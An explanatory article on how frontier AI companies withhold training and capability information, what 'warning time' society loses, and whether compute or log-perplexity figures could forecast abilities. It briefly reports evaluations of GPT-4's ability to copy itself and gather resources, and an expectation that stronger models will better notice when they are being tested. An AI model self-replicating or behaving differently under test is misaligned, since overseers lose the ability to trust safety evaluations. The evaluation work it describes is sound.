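# Secret frontier AI training, surprise releases and the warning time society loses

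## What do AI companies keep secret, and what is warning time?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists when it is trained. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. These companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, and their staff often work with a new model for months before outsiders hear of it. Schools, banks, software firms and parliaments have to adjust to whatever is released, and some are slow to do so. People who study AI policy disagree about whether the companies' secrecy takes away time these institutions need or spares them a lot of unimportant information.

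### How a frontier model comes about

The work starts with a computing cluster of many thousands of specialised chips, wired together in one or more data centres. Outsiders can see this stage fairly well, because chip makers report their sales and data centres are hard to hide. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing capacity five of the top developers use across research, training and inference (running finished models for users). An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the TPUs (Google's AI chips) Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped the quarter before. Such figures set an upper limit on the computing power in any one training run, but don't show what share of a company's chips the run uses.

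Pretraining comes next. It is the first and most general training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares pretraining to building a compressor and describes the later stages as ways of drawing out abilities that the compressor already has.

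While a pretraining run is under way, the company can learn a good deal about the model, but outsiders learn nothing unless the company tells them. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error shortly after the run began, by extrapolating from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

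Post-training comes next. For GPT-4, people judged the model's answers and OpenAI trained it towards the answers they preferred, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. More recent post-training also includes extensive training on reasoning problems. Outsiders cannot see any of this either.

Next the company tests the model, sometimes with invited experts, and its staff begin using it in their own work, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders usually learn of this stage late. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended in July, August–September and September–October. Staff with access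 to the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Although this estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and is weak evidence of productivity, it strongly suggests that staff were already relying on models the public could not use.

The company then announces the model, usually with a system card, a document describing test results and risks. It may release the model the same day or much later. Once customers have the model, outsiders can test what it can do instead of relying on the company's word. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

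Finally, rivals match the capability. The most important rivals here are the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because once they match it, no company controls who has it. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) put their lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months.

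### What a company can withhold

Training secrecy means withholding how a model was made, such as the compute, data and methods used. Capability secrecy means withholding what an existing model can do, or that it exists. A company can also keep a model's release date secret. It can keep any one of these secret while disclosing another.

In March 2023, OpenAI published detailed exam results for GPT-4, including a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. In the same report, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

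Anthropic took a different approach in 2026, showing METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and letting it interview Anthropic's researchers. METR was free to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. So outsiders know that stronger models exist and roughly how fast they are improving, but must rely on METR's judgment for much of the rest.

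Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument for keeping training methods secret, but a weaker one for keeping capabilities secret. A rival who hears what a model can do gets some useful information, namely that such a model is possible, but learns little about how to build one.

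The better argument for keeping AI capabilities secret is about security. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) mostly argues for earlier testing and more disclosure, because thieves, reckless employees or a misbehaving model can do damage before any release. But METR concedes in the footnotes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection. It compares this to software flaws, where responsible disclosure does not mean announcing a flaw as soon as someone finds it.

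AI companies' silence about release dates perhaps deserves more attention than it gets. If a school or a bank knows when a model will be released and what it can do, it can judge whether to act this month or next year. It can't work out what to prepare for from the date alone.

### Notice, warning time and response time

Notice is the first credible information about a coming capability to reach people outside the company. A rumour doesn't count. Two quantities follow from the date of notice:

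- warning time = date effects begin − date of notice
- time lost to secrecy = date of notice − date the developer knew

The time before notice and the time after it add up to the whole period from the developer's knowledge to the first effects on society. If the company gives notice earlier and changes nothing else, the time before notice shrinks, the time after it grows by the same amount, and the total stays the same.

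Response time is the time a given body needs to prepare. Surprise does harm when warning time is shorter than response time. Suppose a developer learns on 1 January that its new model can find flaws in common banking software, announces this on 1 June, and releases the model on 1 July. Warning time is one month, and secrecy has taken away another five. A software firm that can patch its product in two weeks is ready by the release, so the secrecy does it no harm. A bank that needs four months to replace an old system is not ready, but would have been if it had heard in January. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law is late in either case, although six months' warning would be better than one. Secrecy therefore does the clearest damage to bodies like the bank, whose response time is longer than the warning they got but shorter than the warning they could have had.

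Real cases are more complicated than this. Notice reaches different people on different dates, so a regulator may have months of warning while the public has none. It is also often unclear when the developer knew. A company may expect a better model from the start of the training run but discover a particular skill only through testing, and until then it has nothing specific to disclose. Effects can also begin before release. If someone steals a model, or the company uses it to speed up work on the next one, society may feel the consequences before it gets any notice, in which case warning time is negative.

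### GPT-4 as a worked case

GPT-4 is a useful example because OpenAI later gave the dates. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI wrote that the model "finished training in August of 2022". The programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's release announcement the day it was published, 14 March 2023.

| Date | What happened | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training. OpenAI recruits outside experts to test it. | Rumours |
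| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. | That ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5 series |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a new Bing chatbot to testers. | That its OpenAI model was stronger than ChatGPT, but not which model it was |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. Microsoft confirms that Bing had been using it. | The name and the test scores, but not the size or compute |

August to 14 March is six and a half to seven and a half months, depending on the day in August. OpenAI wrote that it had spent "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", which is correct only if August and March both count as whole months. In the announcement that Willison quoted, OpenAI describes six months of "iteratively aligning" the model, and its staff gave a similar account to Fortune (2023). Since aligning a model involves further training, "finished training" almost certainly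 refers to pretraining.

Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day it was announced. If that date counts as both notice and first effects, and OpenAI knew about the model in August 2022, then warning time was zero and about seven months were lost to secrecy. If Microsoft's hint on 7 February counts as notice, the loss falls to between five and just over six months. Warning time barely increases, though, because Bing testers were already using GPT-4 by then.

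In August, OpenAI may have known only part of what GPT-4 could do. It found that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining, and that on multiple-choice questions the model did equally well on average before and after human feedback. The ability was therefore there in August, whether or not anybody had measured all of it, so seven months is best read as the upper end of how long OpenAI knew before the public did.

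Some outsiders did hear early, because OpenAI began recruiting testers in August from fields that included cybersecurity, law, education and economics. OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on its deployment plan since early August to make the launch safer. That work was a reason to delay the release, but if OpenAI had announced the delay, everybody would have had seven months of warning instead of none. OpenAI's defenders explain the silence as a wish to avoid hype.

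The shortfall probably did limited harm. OpenAI judged GPT-4's cyber abilities not vastly better than those of earlier models, and an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, concluded after a preliminary test that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. A university that wanted a term to rethink its take-home exams could fairly complain. The same seven months would matter much more for a model with dangerous skills.

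### What companies publish now

AI companies have become more secretive about training since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers yearly, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But individual cases also suggest that companies are disclosing less. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, noted that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 and that Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. Companies were still fairly willing to publish capability and risk evaluations, but were most secretive about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release.

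Epoch AI records a model's training compute when the company publishes it. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, its researchers estimate the figure from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. If the company keeps those inputs secret too, outsiders cannot make the estimate, and Epoch AI leaves the model out of its counts. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

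As of October 2026, no published compute estimate had turned up for any of that year's closed frontier models, and Epoch AI's list of findings up to late November includes none. Online commentators have guessed from Anthropic's total chip supply that its Claude Mythos Preview used around 10²⁷ FLOP, but they present this as speculation.

In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the average error in predicting the next token of held-out text) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity measures how well pretraining worked, but readers can't work out from it how much compute was used. Microsoft then published a figure for one of its models. Anthropic had not done so by the end of the month, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that one reason could be legal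 limits on what a newly listed company may say.

### The two claims

Some argue that the time between a developer's discovery and its effects is limited, so every month of secrecy leaves other people a month less to prepare. METR gives the example of image generation. People who don't know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of anything are easy to fool, but they can learn to distrust pictures once they know. Secrecy also misleads people about how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably believe that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed, although the unreleased models show that it had.

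Some people defend secrecy because they think it spares society hype and false alarms. They argue that early news about a model is mostly guesswork, since even its makers cannot predict everything it will do. Announcements based on guesses push rivals to race and lawmakers to react to a capability that may never arrive, and after a few such warnings people stop listening. On this view, a company does better to finish and test the model, then announce it once.

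## Was ChatGPT a shock because its training was secret?

People who think secrecy leaves society unprepared often point to ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 with no advance publicity, and two months later tens of millions of people were using it. Schools, employers and governments had to decide quickly how to respond. OpenAI had not published how it trained the model inside ChatGPT, and it had already finished training a stronger one, GPT-4, which it did not announce until March 2023. These facts alone do not show that the secrecy caused the shock.

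Secrecy about training explains very little of the shock ChatGPT caused. Software developers had been able to use almost the same technology for most of 2022, and the public's response surprised OpenAI's own staff. Secrecy about GPT-4 explains somewhat more, though it mostly explains what happened in 2023.

### What was public before the release

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and published its scale. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI put the training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the total was

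3,640 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020, that the total was only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

OpenAI then let a limited number of outsiders use GPT-3, and later sold access more widely through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, and described the method in a paper that year. The GPT-3.5 models also came out months before ChatGPT. Heaven (2023) points out in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI pitched none of these earlier models to the public.

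By January 2022 at the latest, outsiders could see that a model could follow written instructions and produce fluent text. That gave them ten months of warning before ChatGPT, or thirty months counting from the GPT-3 paper. A university worried about take-home essays could have paid a developer to run its essay questions through InstructGPT in spring 2022.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI did not publish the size, training compute or training data of the GPT-3.5 models. It also kept quiet about GPT-4. According to TechYes (2024), GPT-4 was in development with extra features such as web browsing when the ChatGPT team was choosing a launch date, and some staff wanted to delay the chatbot until it could run on the better model.

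Outsiders would not have learned much from GPT-3.5's training details, judging by what OpenAI's researchers told Heaven in early 2023. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. John Schulman, a co-founder, said its scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors. He thought the difference was that people found ChatGPT easier to access and use. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT shared a base model and that OpenAI had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a little.

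The people interviewed had a stake in the matter. The interviews appeared on 3 March 2023, eleven days before OpenAI announced GPT-4, and people who already had a much better model might well play down the old one. But developers with API access could test the claim themselves. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* also describes rivals at bigger companies who were annoyed by the hype because the underlying technology was not strictly new.

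Fedus did say that one change, the conversational data, had a large positive effect, and OpenAI had not told outsiders about it before the launch. But OpenAI added that data in post-training, and a compute figure for the model would not have revealed it. Someone who knew how many FLOP it took to train GPT-3.5 would have had no reason to expect that a modest amount of dialogue data would turn it into something millions of people wanted to talk to.

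### OpenAI did not see it coming either

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the staff in a February 2023 Forbes article, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the autumn of 2022 the company shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields. Those tools didn't catch on internally, and in November the company went back to the chatbot.

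OpenAI staff had reasons to expect little from ChatGPT. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier in the year, and Meta had taken down another, Galactica, after three days because it made up research. Some OpenAI employees used the company's newest models every day and thought a chatbot built on two-year-old technology might seem boring. A press report that Willison (2023) quotes describes a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman tweeted that it reached a million within five days. According to Business Insider, he later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4.

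The company did have some private evidence. It had been testing earlier versions with selected users for a few months, and Fedus said their reaction had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product. That confidence fell far short of predicting that ChatGPT would go viral, and even in March 2023 Leike told Heaven that he did not understand why it had.

This weakens the claim that secrecy caused the shock. If OpenAI had warned schools in October 2022, it would have told them that a chat version of an existing model might come out, that its test scores were about the same as before, and that the company's own staff were not very excited about it. A head teacher would reasonably not have acted on that. Schools needed to know how people would respond to the chatbot, and OpenAI did not know that.

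OpenAI did keep the launch itself quiet, even from its own board. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said in May 2024 that the board had not been told beforehand. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* quotes her: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Fortune (2024) reports that she gave this as one example of the chief executive, Sam Altman, withholding information from the board over several years. The launch was so low-key that many employees missed it too, including some who worked on safety. The failure to tell the board may therefore have been innocent, but that doesn't excuse it, because the board was supposed to oversee the company.

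Toner's account is good evidence of weak oversight but poor evidence about training secrecy, because the board lacked information about the release plan. OpenAI revived the chatbot only in November, so even if it had announced its plans the day it made them, it could have given the public at most a month's notice.

### How large was the surprise?

User numbers, the best-known measure of the shock, measure how popular ChatGPT was. They are evidence of surprise only when compared with a prediction, and the betting pool is the only prediction of that kind. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, but the figure for the end of January 2023 is less certain. Many accounts give 100 million, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) repeats as an estimate. Khaleej Times reports more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, citing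 two people who knew the company's figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, trusts the lower figure more because he traces the higher one to a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million was unusually fast growth, since Instagram took nearly a year to reach its first ten million.

Share prices are a better test, because they already include what investors expect and should move only on news. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked whether the release changed the value of companies whose employees do work that a language model could help with or replace. They started from a US government list of 19,265 tasks that make up 923 occupations. A language model gave each task a score:

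- 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes
- 0.5 if that would need extra software on top of ChatGPT
- 0 otherwise

An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a company's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by how many people it employs in each. IBM had high exposure and Starbucks had low exposure.

The researchers then sorted 2,518 listed companies into five groups by exposure and compared the top group with the bottom one. From the release on 30 November through the next ten trading days, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.44% more per trading day than shares in the least exposed, or almost 5% in total. The two groups had not been drifting apart beforehand, and the gap did not close afterwards. The result held when the researchers compared companies within the same industry and when they left out the technology sector.

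Investors as a group had therefore not priced in a technology that developers could already buy, most likely because few of them had looked at it. Eisfeldt and colleagues write that a large change in accessibility and a massive amount of attention made it possible to study the effects almost in real time, whereas older technologies spread slowly. They did not test that explanation against others, and they chose the two-week window partly based on how much people were tweeting about ChatGPT. Other news could also have favoured office-based companies in the same fortnight, although the study adjusted for the usual market-wide factors. Some investors may have taken the chatbot as a sign that better models were on the way. If so, part of the price movement reflected a guess about GPT-4 that OpenAI could have confirmed or corrected.

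The effects on workers also came fast. Eisfeldt and colleagues compared job adverts and wages before and after the release, using data up to autumn 2023. They found that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another had 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly pay. The drop in adverts was larger where the exposed tasks were the core of the job, as for proofreaders and web developers. Hiring in these jobs may have slowed for other reasons too, but the pattern also appears within single companies, so a general slump in some industries is a less likely explanation. A proofreader who first heard of language models in December 2022 had a few months of warning.

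### What happened to expert forecasts

AI researchers should have been the hardest people to surprise, since they read the papers and could use the API. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts combines the answers into a single forecast and reports the year in which the chance reaches 50%.

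| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first published as 2059) |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Grace (2022) posted the results of the second survey on 4 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. The forecast date had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but it then came forward 13 years in 14 months. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2022 result has two dates because they later cleaned the data and changed the code slightly. The results of the December 2024 survey were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date came forward another five years, again over 14 months.

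There are several reasons to be cautious about treating the drop from 2060 to 2047 as a measure of shock. A different question in the same surveys, about when every occupation could be automated, gave 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, a shift of 48 years. These dates are so much later than 2060 and 2047 that respondents can't have had one settled timeline in mind. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each answer and combine the curves. And when Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and those for 11 of the tasks moved later.

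That last result would be surprising if researchers had suddenly learned a lot of technical facts, because their specific forecasts should then have moved too. It seems more likely that many of them became more willing to take the general possibility seriously. A year in which the public, the press and several governments started talking about AI would have that effect, whether or not anyone had published a compute figure.

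The survey also can't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because between the two rounds OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released Bard, Anthropic released its first two Claude models, and researchers and executives signed two widely publicised letters about AI risk. The earlier period is still informative, because it includes the publication of GPT-3 with its full scale, and the forecast moved by only one year.

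Secrecy can also affect these numbers by changing who is surveyed. Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The forecasts therefore come disproportionately from people who cannot see unreleased models.

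### Gwern Branwen's warning

If publishing a model's scale gives people time to prepare, the publication of GPT-3 should have done so, and for at least one reader it did. Gwern argued in 2020 that GPT-3 had improved as OpenAI's scaling research predicted, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A larger model with the same simple design had learned more facts and had also picked up the ability to do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had specifically trained it to do. He concluded that companies could build much larger models, with trillions of parameters, for something like $10 million to $100 million each, and suggested that a model 100 to 1,000 times the size would be worth trying. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million by the estimate he used.

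He was also scathing about AI researchers. He thought they had no coherent account of how progress happens, did not learn from failed predictions, and would give the same reassuring comments whether or not scaling worked. The AI Impacts surveys support his view to some extent, since their forecast date barely moved in the two years after he wrote.

Hardly anyone outside the field noticed GPT-3 at first. According to Gwern, OpenAI released it with no blog post or media campaign, researchers showed little interest, and the public took some notice only once OpenAI let people try the model. OpenAI had disclosed enough to support a good forecast, but the disclosure did very little to prepare anyone.

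Gwern's essay gave only limited warning of ChatGPT. He didn't say when a widely used product would come or what form it would take, and he wrote that he did not know how to predict which abilities would emerge at which scale. He even thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. A minister or head teacher who believed every word would have known that language models were going to get much better, but not to prepare for December 2022. In hindsight one can nearly always find somebody who was right, and many confident predictions about AI in 2020 came to nothing. Gwern has also added to the text since, so not every line dates from that year.

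Gwern also noticed that the standard language benchmarks missed most of what impressed him about GPT-3. Schulman made much the same point about ChatGPT two and a half years later, saying that its scores were about the same as before but people responded to it quite differently. So neither published scale nor published test scores would have given the public a good idea of what was coming. In both cases, people understood what the model could do when they could type something in and read the reply.

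Training disclosure is still useful. OpenAI made the next essay of this kind harder to write by withholding GPT-3.5's scale. A warning that few people act on can still help those few, and the audience for such warnings was probably larger by 2022 than in 2020.

### Comparing the releases

OpenAI's three best-known releases of the period, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, make a rough natural experiment. OpenAI published the scale of GPT-3 but not of ChatGPT or GPT-4, and it offered only ChatGPT free to everyone. The GPT-3.5 models on the API are a useful fourth case.

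| Release | Scale published? | Who could use it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | Nobody at first, then a limited group | Little until people could try it |
| GPT-3.5 on the API, 2022 | No | Developers | Little public notice |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No | Anyone, free | A million users in five days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | No | Paying subscribers, and testers of Microsoft's Bing | Intense, from a public already watching |

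Either secrecy or easier access could explain the different reactions to GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI published GPT-3's scale and the reaction was muted, then withheld the scale of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both caused an uproar. Access also became free or easy at nearly the same time.

The GPT-3.5 models help separate the effect of secrecy from that of access. OpenAI also withheld their scale, and there was no shock. When it later offered much the same technology through a free chat window, still keeping those details secret, there was a shock within days. GPT-3's scale was public throughout, and people became interested when they could try it. In both cases, the reaction changed with access while the level of secrecy stayed the same.

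Free access alone wasn't enough. Meta also released public chatbots in 2022, and they failed. People had to find ChatGPT useful, and its instruction training and conversational data seem to have mattered a lot for that.

Four cases are too few to settle the matter, because the releases differed in price, interface, capability, timing and publicity as well as secrecy. They also aren't independent. ChatGPT created much of the audience for GPT-4, which might have caused a much smaller stir if it had come first. No single measure of the reaction covers all four releases. GPT-3 has no user count comparable to ChatGPT's, and the 2023 survey lumps ChatGPT and GPT-4 together. The access explanation is more convincing because it also fits what the participants said and the way interest in GPT-3 grew, whereas the secrecy explanation relies almost entirely on the coincidence in timing.

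### What secrecy can explain

Secrecy had almost nothing to do with how many people used ChatGPT. They signed up because it was free, needed no technical skill and answered in ordinary language. If OpenAI had published in the summer of 2022 how much compute it had used to train GPT-3.5, probably just as many people would have signed up, and no more of them would have been ready for it.

The share prices moved mostly because investors had not been paying attention. Investment firms could afford API access and had strong reasons to look, yet the exposed companies were still priced as if the technology did not exist. Secrecy about GPT-4 may account for some of the movement, if investors were partly guessing at what would come next.

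Secrecy best explains the shift in expert forecasts. Researchers already had access to the earlier models, so ChatGPT should have taught them relatively little, but GPT-4 was real news to them. Grace posted the survey with the 2059 date in the same month that GPT-4 finished training, so her respondents had answered without knowing about it. If OpenAI had published the model's exam results that autumn, some of the 13-year shift would probably have come several months sooner, giving people who advise governments more time to think. Disclosing only the number of FLOP in the training run would have been a much weaker signal than showing what the model could do, at least to anyone GPT-3 had not already persuaded.

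The reaction to ChatGPT came mostly from how easy it was to access and use, not from OpenAI hiding how it was made. It was a shock because so few people had looked at what was already on sale. GPT-4 is a better example of the problem with secrecy, since even members of the public who were paying close attention had no way to examine it until early 2023.

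## Would knowing the scale of a training run have shown what was coming?

If OpenAI had published GPT-4's training compute in August 2022, when it finished pretraining the model, readers would have needed two more steps to get a warning from it. They would have had to estimate how well a model trained with that much compute predicts text, and then what a model that predicts text that well can do. AI researchers are good at the first estimate when they know how the company trains its models. So far nobody, including the companies, has been good at the second.

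### From compute to prediction error

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure log-perplexity, researchers run the model on text it has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually followed, and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the calculation for a short sentence. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, whereas one given 0.1 adds 2.30.

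When a developer trains a series of models with the same recipe and more compute each time, log-perplexity falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call the formula for that curve a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

- L(C) is the log-perplexity of a model trained with compute C.
- C is training compute, here in multiples of the smallest model's.
- L∞ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never completely predictable.
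- a is the distance between the smallest model's error and the floor.
- b sets how quickly extra compute closes that distance.

Take some invented numbers: a floor of 0.60, a = 0.40 and b = 0.1.

| Compute, C | Distance above the floor, 0.40·C^(−0.1) | Log-perplexity, L(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.918 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.852 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 10,000 | 0.159 | 0.759 |

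Every tenfold increase in compute closes about a fifth of the remaining gap between a model's error and its minimum, L∞. A developer that has trained the three smallest models can use their errors to estimate a, b and L∞, then predict the error of the next two models before paying to train them. OpenAI did something similar when it forecast GPT-4's final error from much smaller models.

Outsiders are in a worse position, because a, b and L∞ depend on the recipe, including the model's design and data mixture, and companies keep that secret too. The recipe also improves over time, so the same FLOP count produces a lower error in 2026 than it did in 2023. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said log-perplexity is a much better thing to track than compute, because a large part of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from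 using compute more efficiently.

Size can also mislead when comparing models from different companies. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) compared models that anyone can download and found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters (the ones a model uses on each token). Someone who knew only the models' sizes would have expected Llama Scout to do better.

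### From prediction error to abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, argues that a large model's error on a broad mix of text is predictable but its specific abilities are not. The predictable improvement encourages companies to keep building bigger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen after release.

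Part of the surprise comes from how people score the models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and that the model gets each one right independently with probability p. Its pass rate is p^20, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.7, 12% at p = 0.9 and 54% at p = 0.97. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but anyone who looks only at pass rates sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Some researchers have concluded that such sudden abilities are artefacts of the scoring. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't help the people who have to prepare, because a break-in tool that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time still usually fails to get in.

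Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found another reason that applies even to simple multiple-choice tests. They ran five families of openly available models, whose training compute they could calculate, on twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed training compute. They repeated the measurement at each stage of converting a model's raw probability for the right answer into a score of right or wrong.

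On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the raw probability that models assigned to the correct answer followed compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities of the answers on offer so that they added up to one reduced that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

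Test results are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other words. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. A scaling law could have forecast that the right answer's probability would double, but the larger model now picks the wrong answer. To forecast the test result, a researcher would also need to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible, but they did not have them.

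The study is limited because its largest models had around 13 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and it looked at correlations question by question. It also cites work in which scores averaged over dozens of benchmarks follow compute more clearly. So a forecaster with a good loss curve can probably say something about a model's general ability. But a government or a software company needs to know about particular skills, such as cyberattacks and virology.

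### OpenAI's numbers

Until November 2026, outsiders could apply these arguments only to small models or to the little data that companies had published. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that AI companies usually treat their internal pretraining figures as trade secrets. On 22 November OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gave the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same test set, a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training.

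Log-perplexity is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%. The table adds these percentages to the values and abilities in Pachocki's post.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
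| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

These small differences compound over a passage. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, so a typical 100-token passage is e^15, or about three million, times as probable under the better model.

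Pachocki gives the score so much weight because he thinks post-training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. He left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and the groundbreaking results started. It knew which ability to look for and had tested for it repeatedly, but Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these log-perplexity values. He cannot say which abilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 range, and acknowledges that OpenAI may not have tests for them yet. He does expect models in that range to be better at noticing when someone is testing them, which would make safety tests less informative.

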